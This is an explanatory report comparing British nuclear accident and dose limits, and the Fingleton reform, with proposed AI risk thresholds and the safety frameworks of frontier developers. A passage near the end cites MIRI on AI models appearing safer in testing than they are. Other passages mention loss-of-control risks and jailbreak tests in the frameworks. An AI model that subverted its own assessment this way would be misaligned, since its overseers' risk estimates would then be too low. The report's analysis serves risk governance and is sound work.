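The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grew out of HSE's nuclear inspectorate, sets out its figures in its Safety Assessment Principles. The 2014 edition called the upper figure for each risk the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, gives these frequencies for accidents:

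| Consequence | What the operator adds up | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | All accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | All accidents at the site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Dose above 1,000 mSv to someone off the site | All accidents at one facility | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
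| Dose above 2,000 mSv to someone on the site | Nothing: each accident counts separately | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A site with two reactors and a waste store must therefore add up the risks from all three before comparing the total with the limit for 100 deaths. That limit is ten times stricter than HSE's line for chemical sites, which allows an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. ONR's lower level for such accidents equals the Dutch reference value.

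ONR's limit for 100 deaths is a single point, so an accident that killed 10,000 people would count the same as one that killed 100. ONR covers the largest accidents with a separate principle, under which operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any accident sequence that could cause a large or early release. A sequence is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if operators are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely.

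Ten sites exactly at ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 would together reach the 1988 fleet limit. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), from the energy department (DESNZ), counts nine operating reactors. Even if each stood on its own site and was exactly at ONR's limit, the total would be 9 in 100,000, just within the old fleet limit. The absence of a fleet limit would matter more if Britain built many new stations.

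The government plans a fleet of small reactors at Wylfa, in Wales, where a single site limit would cover them all. Five reactors at one site have to share a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 500,000 each on average. If a company put them on five sites, each reactor could have the full 1 in 100,000, and the national total could be five times as high. But the people near any one site might be safer, because they would live near fewer reactors.

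These accident levels are guidance for inspectors, not law. A plant above an upper level can keep running only if its operator shows that no further risk reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise they consider shutting the plant down.

ONR also allows periods of higher risk, for example during unusual repairs, but does not let operators justify them solely by averaging the risk over the year. If a plant ran for one month at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, that month would add 1 in 12,000 to the year's total, which is below the upper level. The operator would still have to show that it had suitable precautions for that month.

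### Fingleton's review

In early 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, commissioned a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) argued that regulators and companies had come to focus on getting risks "as low as" possible and to neglect what was "reasonably practicable". He wanted the government to define tolerable risk for nuclear power, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits as well as the dangers. He calculated that one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Regulators cannot weigh that benefit in individual decisions, but the government could when it decides how much risk to tolerate.

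Fingleton also proposed that the government direct ONR to presume that a risk is ALARP once it falls to the broadly acceptable level, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise.

Fingleton's clearest evidence of excessive caution concerned routine radiation, not accidents. Under the standard assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small, 1 mSv gives a person a 5 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by this figure to get an objective of 0.02 mSv a year for people living near a site. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv. ONR said inspectors would not normally pursue reductions below the objective, but Fingleton found that operators and regulators treated it as a target to meet.

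He cites a reactor design whose developers added expensive air filters during the British assessment. The filters cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters reduced a neighbour's yearly risk by about 1 in 200 million.

Fingleton accepted that some of ONR's other targets reflect the potential for very large accidents, though he wanted ONR to review them all. His evidence therefore supports relaxing the objectives for routine doses much more than relaxing the accident limits. However, one of his criticisms bears on the limit for 100 deaths. He noted that the International Commission on Radiological Protection cautions against adding up very low doses to estimate deaths, because it is very uncertain whether risk stays proportional to dose at that level. ONR's count includes eventual deaths far from the site. If risk is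 assumed to be proportional, a release that gave two million people 1 mSv each would count as 100 deaths, although each person would have received less than half the dose of an ordinary year.

Fingleton also challenged the test of gross disproportion. He found the case law inconsistent and cited Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, who had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording".

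Fingleton also complained that the industry often reduced risks one at a time without considering its whole portfolio or the risks of delay. The government has since said that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority will manage risk across the civil sites being dismantled, and the Ministry of Defence across defence sites, so each can spend money where it reduces risk most. These arrangements do not cap the combined risk from competing companies' power stations, a problem HSE could not solve in 1992. The government would be better placed than ONR to set such a cap, because it plans the whole programme while ONR licenses individual sites.

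### The government's response and the tolerability panel

The chancellor accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle at the 2025 Budget, and on 13 March 2026 the government explained how it would carry them out. The government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised an independent expert panel to define the terms of the tolerability framework for the nuclear industry. The panel could not change the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose. It was to report by June 2026, and regulators would then put its advice into their guidance "as appropriate". The government said it would take further action if the result fell short of the intent of Fingleton's recommendation.

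This gave ministers a less direct role than Fingleton had proposed. Experts would interpret the terms and ONR would still write the figures, although the government could intervene afterwards. In the *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (UK Parliament, 2026), ministers said they aimed to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 without reducing protection for workers or the public. The University of Manchester's Dalton Nuclear Institute complained in *A radical reset* that the government had still given little detail on how it would implement the recommendations.

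The panel appears to have missed its deadline. In a consultation document of 27 July, ONR (2026) wrote that it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings. There appears to be no public record of the panel's members or conclusions. A separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, had held its first meeting by 27 July, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), but it oversees the reforms as a whole.

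ONR proposed relaxing its lower levels for radiation doses before it had the findings. The draft raises the level for routine doses to people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for employees who do not work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year. Under the conversion used to set the old 0.02 mSv figure, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the broadly acceptable level that ONR repeats in the same draft. ONR justified the 0.1 mSv figure by citing the doses found around nuclear sites, the accuracy of measurements and the performance of modern designs.

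The draft leaves the accident figures unchanged. ONR lists new values only for routine doses and for faults that a plant is designed to withstand. It also merges the targets for individual risk on and off the site and renames the lower level the "regulatory focus level". Inspectors should not ask for further improvements below that level, though the operator's legal duty continues.

The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. ONR has left open a further revision after that, so the panel's findings could still affect the accident limits.

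### Objections to the reform

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for the reform. In a policy brief excerpted in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, plays down the safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. They suspect a military motive, because they estimate that civil nuclear power gives the submarine programme more than £5 billion a year in support.

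Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. This matters because he wants the benefits of nuclear power to influence how much risk is tolerable. His figure of 4.8 million tonnes of carbon is based on a reactor replacing gas. If the realistic alternative were wind power, the benefit would be much smaller and the case for tolerating more risk much weaker.

The critics are also right that there is a trade-off, although Fingleton expects safety to improve and Starmer insisted that the reform "is not deregulation". For routine radiation, the trade-off is small. Under the draft, inspectors would no longer seek to reduce a neighbour's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv a year. By the standard assumption, that reduction would lower the neighbour's risk by 4 in a million. The money saved may well be worth more than this reduction in risk.

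The campaign group Stop Sizewell C had made a related objection in *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), which criticised Fingleton's interim report for presenting disputed opinions as facts, such as the claim that nuclear technology is critical to Britain's future. Fingleton later made much the same claim in his final report.

*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, considers how the changes might weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law. The government plans to give ONR a legal objective to further economic growth, climate and national security goals, and it has reserved the right to act if the new guidance does not achieve what it wants. Elected ministers have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the country should bear for its electricity, but they are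 also promoting the reactors and could be tempted to set the limit at whatever level their programme needs. Fingleton faced the same conflict when he considered moving ONR to the energy department. Some people warned him that this would put the regulator under a department responsible for promoting nuclear technology, and he made no recommendation.

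## Proposals to set AI risk limits on industrial models

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed limits on AI risk modelled on those in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. Most propose a maximum probability for a stated harm, as industrial limits do, and one group also borrows a British figure. They have paid much less attention to the rule that all of a site's hazards count towards one limit.

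### From a risk limit to a test of the model

Koessler and colleagues cite a limit from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight hours. Because the limit is set per flight hour, it allows more failures per year as airlines fly more. It would allow one every ten years if airlines flew 100 million hours a year, and one every five years if they flew twice as much. An AI limit stated per hour of use would likewise allow more failures per year as more people used AI. Koessler and colleagues also present the F-N diagram, which avoids this problem because it measures accidents per year.

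Koessler and colleagues advise using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds. In an invented example, suppose that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly chance without AI is 1 in 10,000. A model that doubled each group's chance would add another 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. The developer could then give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks, with and without the model's help, and treat a doubled success rate as its capability threshold.

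Whether the model stays within the limit depends on how many groups make the attempt, which no test of the model can measure. With 100 groups, the model would reach the limit by raising their success rate by only 10%.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would bring a company's decisions closer to what society cares about and help it spend its safety budget consistently. For example, £1 million of safeguards might prevent one expected death a year from biological attacks but only a tenth of one from cyberattacks. A company that only had thresholds for biology and hacking capabilities could not see this difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, shares Koessler and colleagues' doubts about estimating AI risk in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked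 to harm in society, but considers them hard to use at present and points out that aviation regulators could base theirs on empirical data.

### A budget for risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to limiting total risk. It defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. A developer can treat this tolerance as a budget and divide it among the capabilities it wants to develop. For instance, a company that concentrates on coding might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks.

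The developer then converts each share into two thresholds, one for a sign of danger, such as a test score, and one for the strength of its safeguards. Any two of the tolerance, the danger and the safeguards determine the third. Suppose that the tolerance for a certain cyberattack is 1% a year and that a model without safeguards would raise the chance to 5%. The safeguards must stop four attacks out of five. If a more capable model would raise the chance to 20%, they must stop 19 out of 20. A developer that cannot achieve this has to halt development until it can. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

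Campos and colleagues prefer to state the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time, but their examples limit the probability of a harm of a given size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 billion both come to an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a limit on expected loss would allow both or neither. A 1% yearly limit on the chance of losing $500 million or more would allow both, but it would also allow a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, which is ten times the expected loss. For chemical plants, a limit on expected loss corresponds to a cap on expected deaths, and a limit on the probability of a given loss corresponds to a single point on an F-N graph.

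The budget also needs a common unit. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers might measure cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties. A company could then keep within each limit, but to move part of its budget from one to the other, it would have to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death.

It is also unclear whether the budget covers all AI developers together or each one separately. The definition refers to the risk society accepts from AI systems in general, but in the example an individual developer uses the budget. One of the proposed tolerances is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each used their full allowance, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 41% a year. HSE faced the same choice when it moved from a limit for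 a whole fleet of reactors to limits for single plants. Even within one company, the proposed risk register would record only the riskiest model's risk level, so it would not show the combined risk of the company's models.

### Intolerable risks and a moving baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) sets out thresholds for eight categories of risk. Some, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, could kill many people, while others, such as discrimination, would not appear on an F-N graph. Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. For example, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals.

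Raman and colleagues would like to add likelihoods to these thresholds. If novices could learn how to make a weapon but had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, the risk might be tolerable. Without reliable estimates of that chance, they set the thresholds low and leave a margin of safety. They also hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, whereas HSE allows an activity in its unacceptable region to continue for exceptional reasons.

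Raman and colleagues take from Koessler and colleagues the rule that a developer's threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it has analysed, because the scenarios it has left out also count towards the total tolerable risk. Suppose that society would accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a developer has analysed two scenarios out of perhaps ten of similar size. The combined risk from those two should then be no more than 2 in 10,000 a year. British engineers reason in the same way when they divide a hazardous site's limit by ten to get a target for one scenario. The rule requires an overall limit to divide, but Raman and colleagues do not propose a figure for one.

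Their warning about baselines matters more for total risk. Developers often estimate a model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the existing risk. If they compare it with models already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next. Twenty releases that each added 10% to the existing risk would multiply it nearly sevenfold. The Dutch rules for transport routes had the same loophole. Raman and colleagues think this loophole is especially dangerous for models whose weights are published, because nobody can withdraw those models later.

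A year later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still listed inconsistent baselines as an unsolved problem. They contrasted the numerical limits in aviation and British nuclear power with the capability thresholds that AI developers use. They deliberately offered no solutions, so the paper proposes no limit.

### The Canvey line applied to AI

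The most direct use of a British limit is also one of the earliest. In March 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a critique of Anthropic's safety policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, wanted the company to define those levels by the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. For the highest level, they took a range of figures from a survey of limits on societal risk:

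| Limit for 1,000 or more deaths | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| HSE, 1991 (loosest in the survey) | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, as later revised | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch reference value (added here for comparison) | 1 in 1 billion |
| Czech Republic (strictest in the survey) | 1 in 10 billion |

The loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues would allow for AI, 1 in 10,000, is a point on the 1991 Canvey line, F = 0.1/N, and so goes back to the government's decision to let the Canvey plants stay open. HSE later replaced this figure, but they keep it in their range because some organisations still use it. The strictest figure is a million times lower, so the proposal leaves most of the decision to a regulator.

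They also want the limit to fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises, and cite F-N curves as the usual way to do this. A line with a slope of −1 that starts from the 1991 figure would allow an event that killed a million people once in 10 million years. It would allow a 1 in 80 billion chance per year of an event that killed all eight billion people alive, though HSE never meant its line to extend so far.

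Anderson-Samways and colleagues borrow HSE's number but use it differently. Their threshold applies to a model's risk before safeguards and is used to decide which safeguards the model needs. For a chemical plant, this would mean estimating the frequency of a toxic release with every alarm and automatic valve removed. HSE's limit applies to the plant as it runs, with its safeguards in place. A developer could therefore classify its model correctly by the proposed threshold and still not know whether the risk remaining after safeguards was tolerable. Anderson-Samways and colleagues say that developers should keep reducing the risk until it is below a specified level, but they do not give a separate figure for that level.

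Anderson-Samways and colleagues make a stronger case for an absolute limit than for any particular figure. When they wrote, Anthropic's tentative definition of its highest level included models that had become the main source of risk in some field, such as biological weapons. They cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% a year. On that estimate, a model would reach the highest level only when it added about another 1% a year, which is 100 times HSE's 1991 limit. If the risk without AI rose to 10%, the threshold for AI would also rise to 10%. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the risk without AI suited it.

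### ALARP and harm without a ceiling

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, borrow the British duty to reduce risk, not a numerical limit. They work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Several AI developers and researchers have adopted the term, but Feakins and colleagues object that these groups mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, in addition to testing it.

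The ALARP duty would require the argument to cover those earlier decisions. For example, a developer that wanted to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons would have to consider changing the training data as well as adding a filter at the end. HSE's two questions to operators, what more they could do and why they had not done it, would apply from the start of the project.

The severity of some AI risks can seem infinite, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes ALARP difficult to apply. ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. If the harm is infinite, every precaution that reduces its probability at all is worth any price, so the comparison doesn't help anyone choose between precautions. Treating human extinction as eight billion deaths keeps the harm finite, though it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. A precaution that cut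 the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion would then prevent eight expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, that is worth £13 million a year. With a proportion factor of ten, a developer would have to spend up to £132 million a year on it. However, nobody can measure a change of 1 in a billion in the risk of extinction.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk from AI, adds another difference from established industries, whose systems cannot subvert their own assessment. A chlorine tank, for example, cannot lower its pressure because it is being inspected. If an AI model appeared safer during testing than it was, its developer's risk estimates would be too low, and adding a margin for random error would not correct them.

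### What each limit covers

| Proposal | What it borrows | Dangers under one limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Limits on probability and severity; the F-N diagram | In their cybercrime example, one harm from one kind of attacker | One AI system |
| Campos and colleagues | Limits set by regulators, such as aviation's | All together in the budget, then separately | AI as a whole by definition, one developer in the example |
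| Raman and colleagues | Scales of severity; margins of safety | Each of eight categories separately | One model |
| Anderson-Samways and colleagues | National limits for accidents with many deaths | Each type of risk separately | One model |
| Feakins and colleagues | ALARP; safety cases | Two dangers in one argument, without a total | One system |

No published proposal appears to draw one F-N line for all the ways an AI developer could cause deaths. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise set a separate threshold for each systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

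What a risk limit applies to can matter as much as its value. Suppose that the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for each type of risk from each model, and that a company offers five models, each just under the limit for four types of risk. If the 20 risks are separate, the company's total is nearly 1 in 500 a year, and ten such companies would together reach about 1 in 50, even though every model is within the limit.

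However, the risks from AI models can overlap, unlike those from separate chemical tanks. If an attacker could use either of two equally helpful models, withdrawing only one would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is zero, but withdrawing both might prevent the attack. Adding up the full risk of each model would count the same attack twice, and adding up the marginal risks would miss it. A limit for the whole developer partly solves this problem, because the developer could compare the world with all of its models to one with none. If the two models belonged to different companies, only an industry-wide limit would capture the risk.

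Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Raman and colleagues warn that testing each model alone may underestimate the risk, because a group of models can outperform any single member. The equivalent on a chemical site is an explosion that bursts a neighbouring tank.

Another possible objection to a combined limit is that it would mix accidents with attacks. As Feakins and colleagues point out, engineers have usually treated safety and security separately. An F-N curve can include both, but attackers look for the weakest safeguard. If a company tightened its defences against one kind of attack, another might become more frequent, so the company could not simply subtract the risk of the first kind from its total.

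### Who should set the limit

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison by Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, reports that government agencies usually define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and companies then have to show that they meet it. Campos and colleagues want the same for AI, through a democratically legitimate process, and ask developers to publish their own risk tolerances until that happens. Raman and colleagues also argue that industry should not decide alone, partly because damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would accept limits set by either a government agency or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

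The largest body of opinion on the question comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, they asked 379 experts in government, business, universities and civil society for their views, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for some of the statements:

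| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
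| There should be different risk thresholds for different types of harm | 1.22 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries should be a basis for AI risk thresholds | 0.61 |
| Thresholds from other industries may not be applicable to AI | 0.82 |

The experts rejected control by companies much more firmly than control by governments. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). Both concerns are reasons not to let the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, set the thresholds. A broad panel could still advise a regulator that made the final decision. Some public body would need a role, since the experts also wanted government authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46).

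Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether the risks from all of a company's models should count together, so the scores are at most weak evidence against a single limit for a whole developer. The survey's examples of different harms were deaths and economic damage, which chemical regulation already separates, since an F-N curve counts only deaths. An expert could consistently want one limit for deaths from misuse, cyberattack and loss of control combined, and another for economic damage. The statement about a single threshold is also ambiguous, because it appeared among questions about how many tiers there should be, and about 10% of the experts answered that they did not know.

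The experts did support the structure of the British framework. They wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty between the two to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). They were neutral (−0.02) about deriving limits from the risks that people accept in everyday life, although that is largely how HSE had set its limit for workers.

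They were also evenly balanced (0.00) on whether a company should be strictly forbidden from deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. They strongly agreed that the company should examine such a system further (1.49). An AI limit that worked this way would resemble the Dutch reference value for large accidents more than the binding Dutch limit on individual risk. The reference value obliges an authority to justify its decision.

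Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They surveyed a small sample, made every question optional, and never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea. Respondents outside the private sector leaned towards basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Companies would therefore probably resist a shift from capability tests to an overall risk limit more than the survey's averages suggest.

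### Nuclear and aviation specialists at the Paris summit

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries and people from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and other organisations. The OECD's account of the meeting does not attribute opinions to individual speakers, so it is unclear how far the nuclear and aviation representatives agreed with one another.

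Under the heading "Beware the analogy", the account gives two reasons why AI is harder to limit than a reactor or an aircraft. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little record of past incidents, and they are general-purpose, so nobody can list all their uses in advance. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Britain is an example, since Farmer proposed his line for reactor accidents in 1967. But this reply addresses only the first reason. A reactor has one main purpose, and Farmer could describe its accidents by the radioactive iodine they released, whereas an AI developer has no comparable single quantity apart from the deaths themselves.

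Participants also warned against applying the same standard to every domain, because the evidence differs. Cybercrime is an established problem with many past cases, while the risk that a model acts beyond human control is much more speculative. This difference is a good reason to report the uncertainty of each estimate separately, but a weaker reason to set separate limits. A family living near a chemical works faces both the fire hazard and the toxic hazard, however well the operator understands each. Leaving the less certain risk out of the total would treat it as zero.

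They also agreed that any threshold involves a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that stating the threshold as a probability can hide this. Britain's choice of 50 deaths in 5,000 years was such a judgement. The participants therefore wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to keep taking part in setting limits for AI.

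## What AI developers and AI laws limit today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish rules for deciding when a model needs more safeguards. The limits in these rules mostly concern what a model can do. None of the versions in force in late 2026 gives a maximum probability of harm, a period over which to measure it, or a numerical total across risk domains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026. OpenAI has its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its legal duties in California and the European Union.

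| Company | Risk domains | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| OpenAI, own policy | Biology and chemistry; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
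| OpenAI, legal duties | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "severe harm", with no figure |
| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity" |

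### Which harms count

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the definition in OpenAI's own policy starts at 40 times as many victims as its legal definition. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal definition but not the policy's. OpenAI says it set the policy's threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Anthropic also keeps legal definitions out of its main policy and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. The policy sets a severity threshold only for novel chemical and biological weapons, which must have the potential to cause consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". COVID-19 caused more than seven million reported deaths, over 100,000 times the 50 deaths in HSE's criterion. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a document written for California's law.

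Meta's framework includes a harm only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause it on that scale, with those skills or at that cost without general-purpose AI. An attack that killed 60 people by a cheap and familiar method could therefore fall outside the framework even if AI made such attacks more common, whereas an F-N curve would include it.

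The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* confirms that developers have no standard numerical definition of severity. For comparison, it cites the British government's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The lack of a common definition would matter even if every company published a probability, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths is a much smaller risk than the same chance of another pandemic.

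### Capability thresholds

The four companies describe the danger from biological weapons in similar ways. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's threshold is a model that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether small groups with low or moderate skills could succeed at complex chemical or biological work.

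Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to a measure of risk. A model reaches the threshold if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This resembles the expected deaths per year at a chemical plant, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much expected harm is too much.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry also include a risk limit without a number. Under them, once a model can help novices make known weapons, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the yearly chance of such harm without AI were 1 in 1,000, one company might consider an increase to 1.1 in 1,000 significant, while another might accept 2 in 1,000.

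The companies use numbers for things they can test or observe. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. Meta rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. Meta's example of adequate safeguards is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get round its refusals.

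These figures are hard to convert into a risk. Suppose a model barely meets the 40% standard, so that 60% of attempts to trick it succeed. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes three has a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But that person would still have much to do before they had a weapon, and the test result does not measure how many people will try to trick the model, how many of them will build a weapon, or how many victims there would be.

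The practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can apply them without estimating how often harm would occur. OpenAI has two levels, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open unprecedented new ones. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that after a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. It did not need to estimate how many attacks Astra would make possible. A chemical company can likewise establish that a tank holds enough chlorine to kill hundreds of people before it works out how often the tank might leak. But the company would then have to estimate that frequency too, whereas OpenAI's framework sets no maximum frequency.

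### The worst scenario instead of the total

Meta comes close to describing a combined assessment. It sets a model's risk level by "aggregation of assessments" across 12 threat scenarios: three for cyberattack, five for chemical and biological weapons and four for loss of control. But a model counts as high risk if its release could substantially contribute to any one of them, so the rating depends on the worst scenario. A model that fell just short of high risk in all 12 scenarios would get the same rating as one that came that close in only one, and Meta could release either without specific safeguards against those threats.

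Google DeepMind similarly deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds. Under this rule, small risks in several domains are not added together if each is below its threshold. British engineers also test scenarios one at a time, but they first divide a limit for the whole site among the scenarios. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind has an overall limit from which to derive its thresholds.

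OpenAI goes further by estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattack, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It publishes no maximum for either, so readers outside the company cannot tell how much risk it accepts. It decides whether to accept the remaining risk by reviewing the tiers in each category and adding safety margins. If the risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not release the model until it has added safeguards.

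Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest AI equivalent to a safety assessment of a whole industrial site. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A British safety report has a similar scope, but an inspector could compare its results with HSE's limits. Anthropic has set no such limits, so two reviewers could agree about the risk and still disagree about whether it was too high.

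### Other companies' risks

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. In its view, if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

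HSE started from much the same premise in 1988, when it considered the risk from a whole family of reactors. But when it gave up the limit for the fleet, it kept a fixed limit for each plant. An operator could not justify exceeding that limit by pointing to a more dangerous plant elsewhere. Google DeepMind, by contrast, may find a release acceptable partly because other available models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, so its own model adds little risk.

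Anthropic has added some protection against misuse of this argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors already create. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

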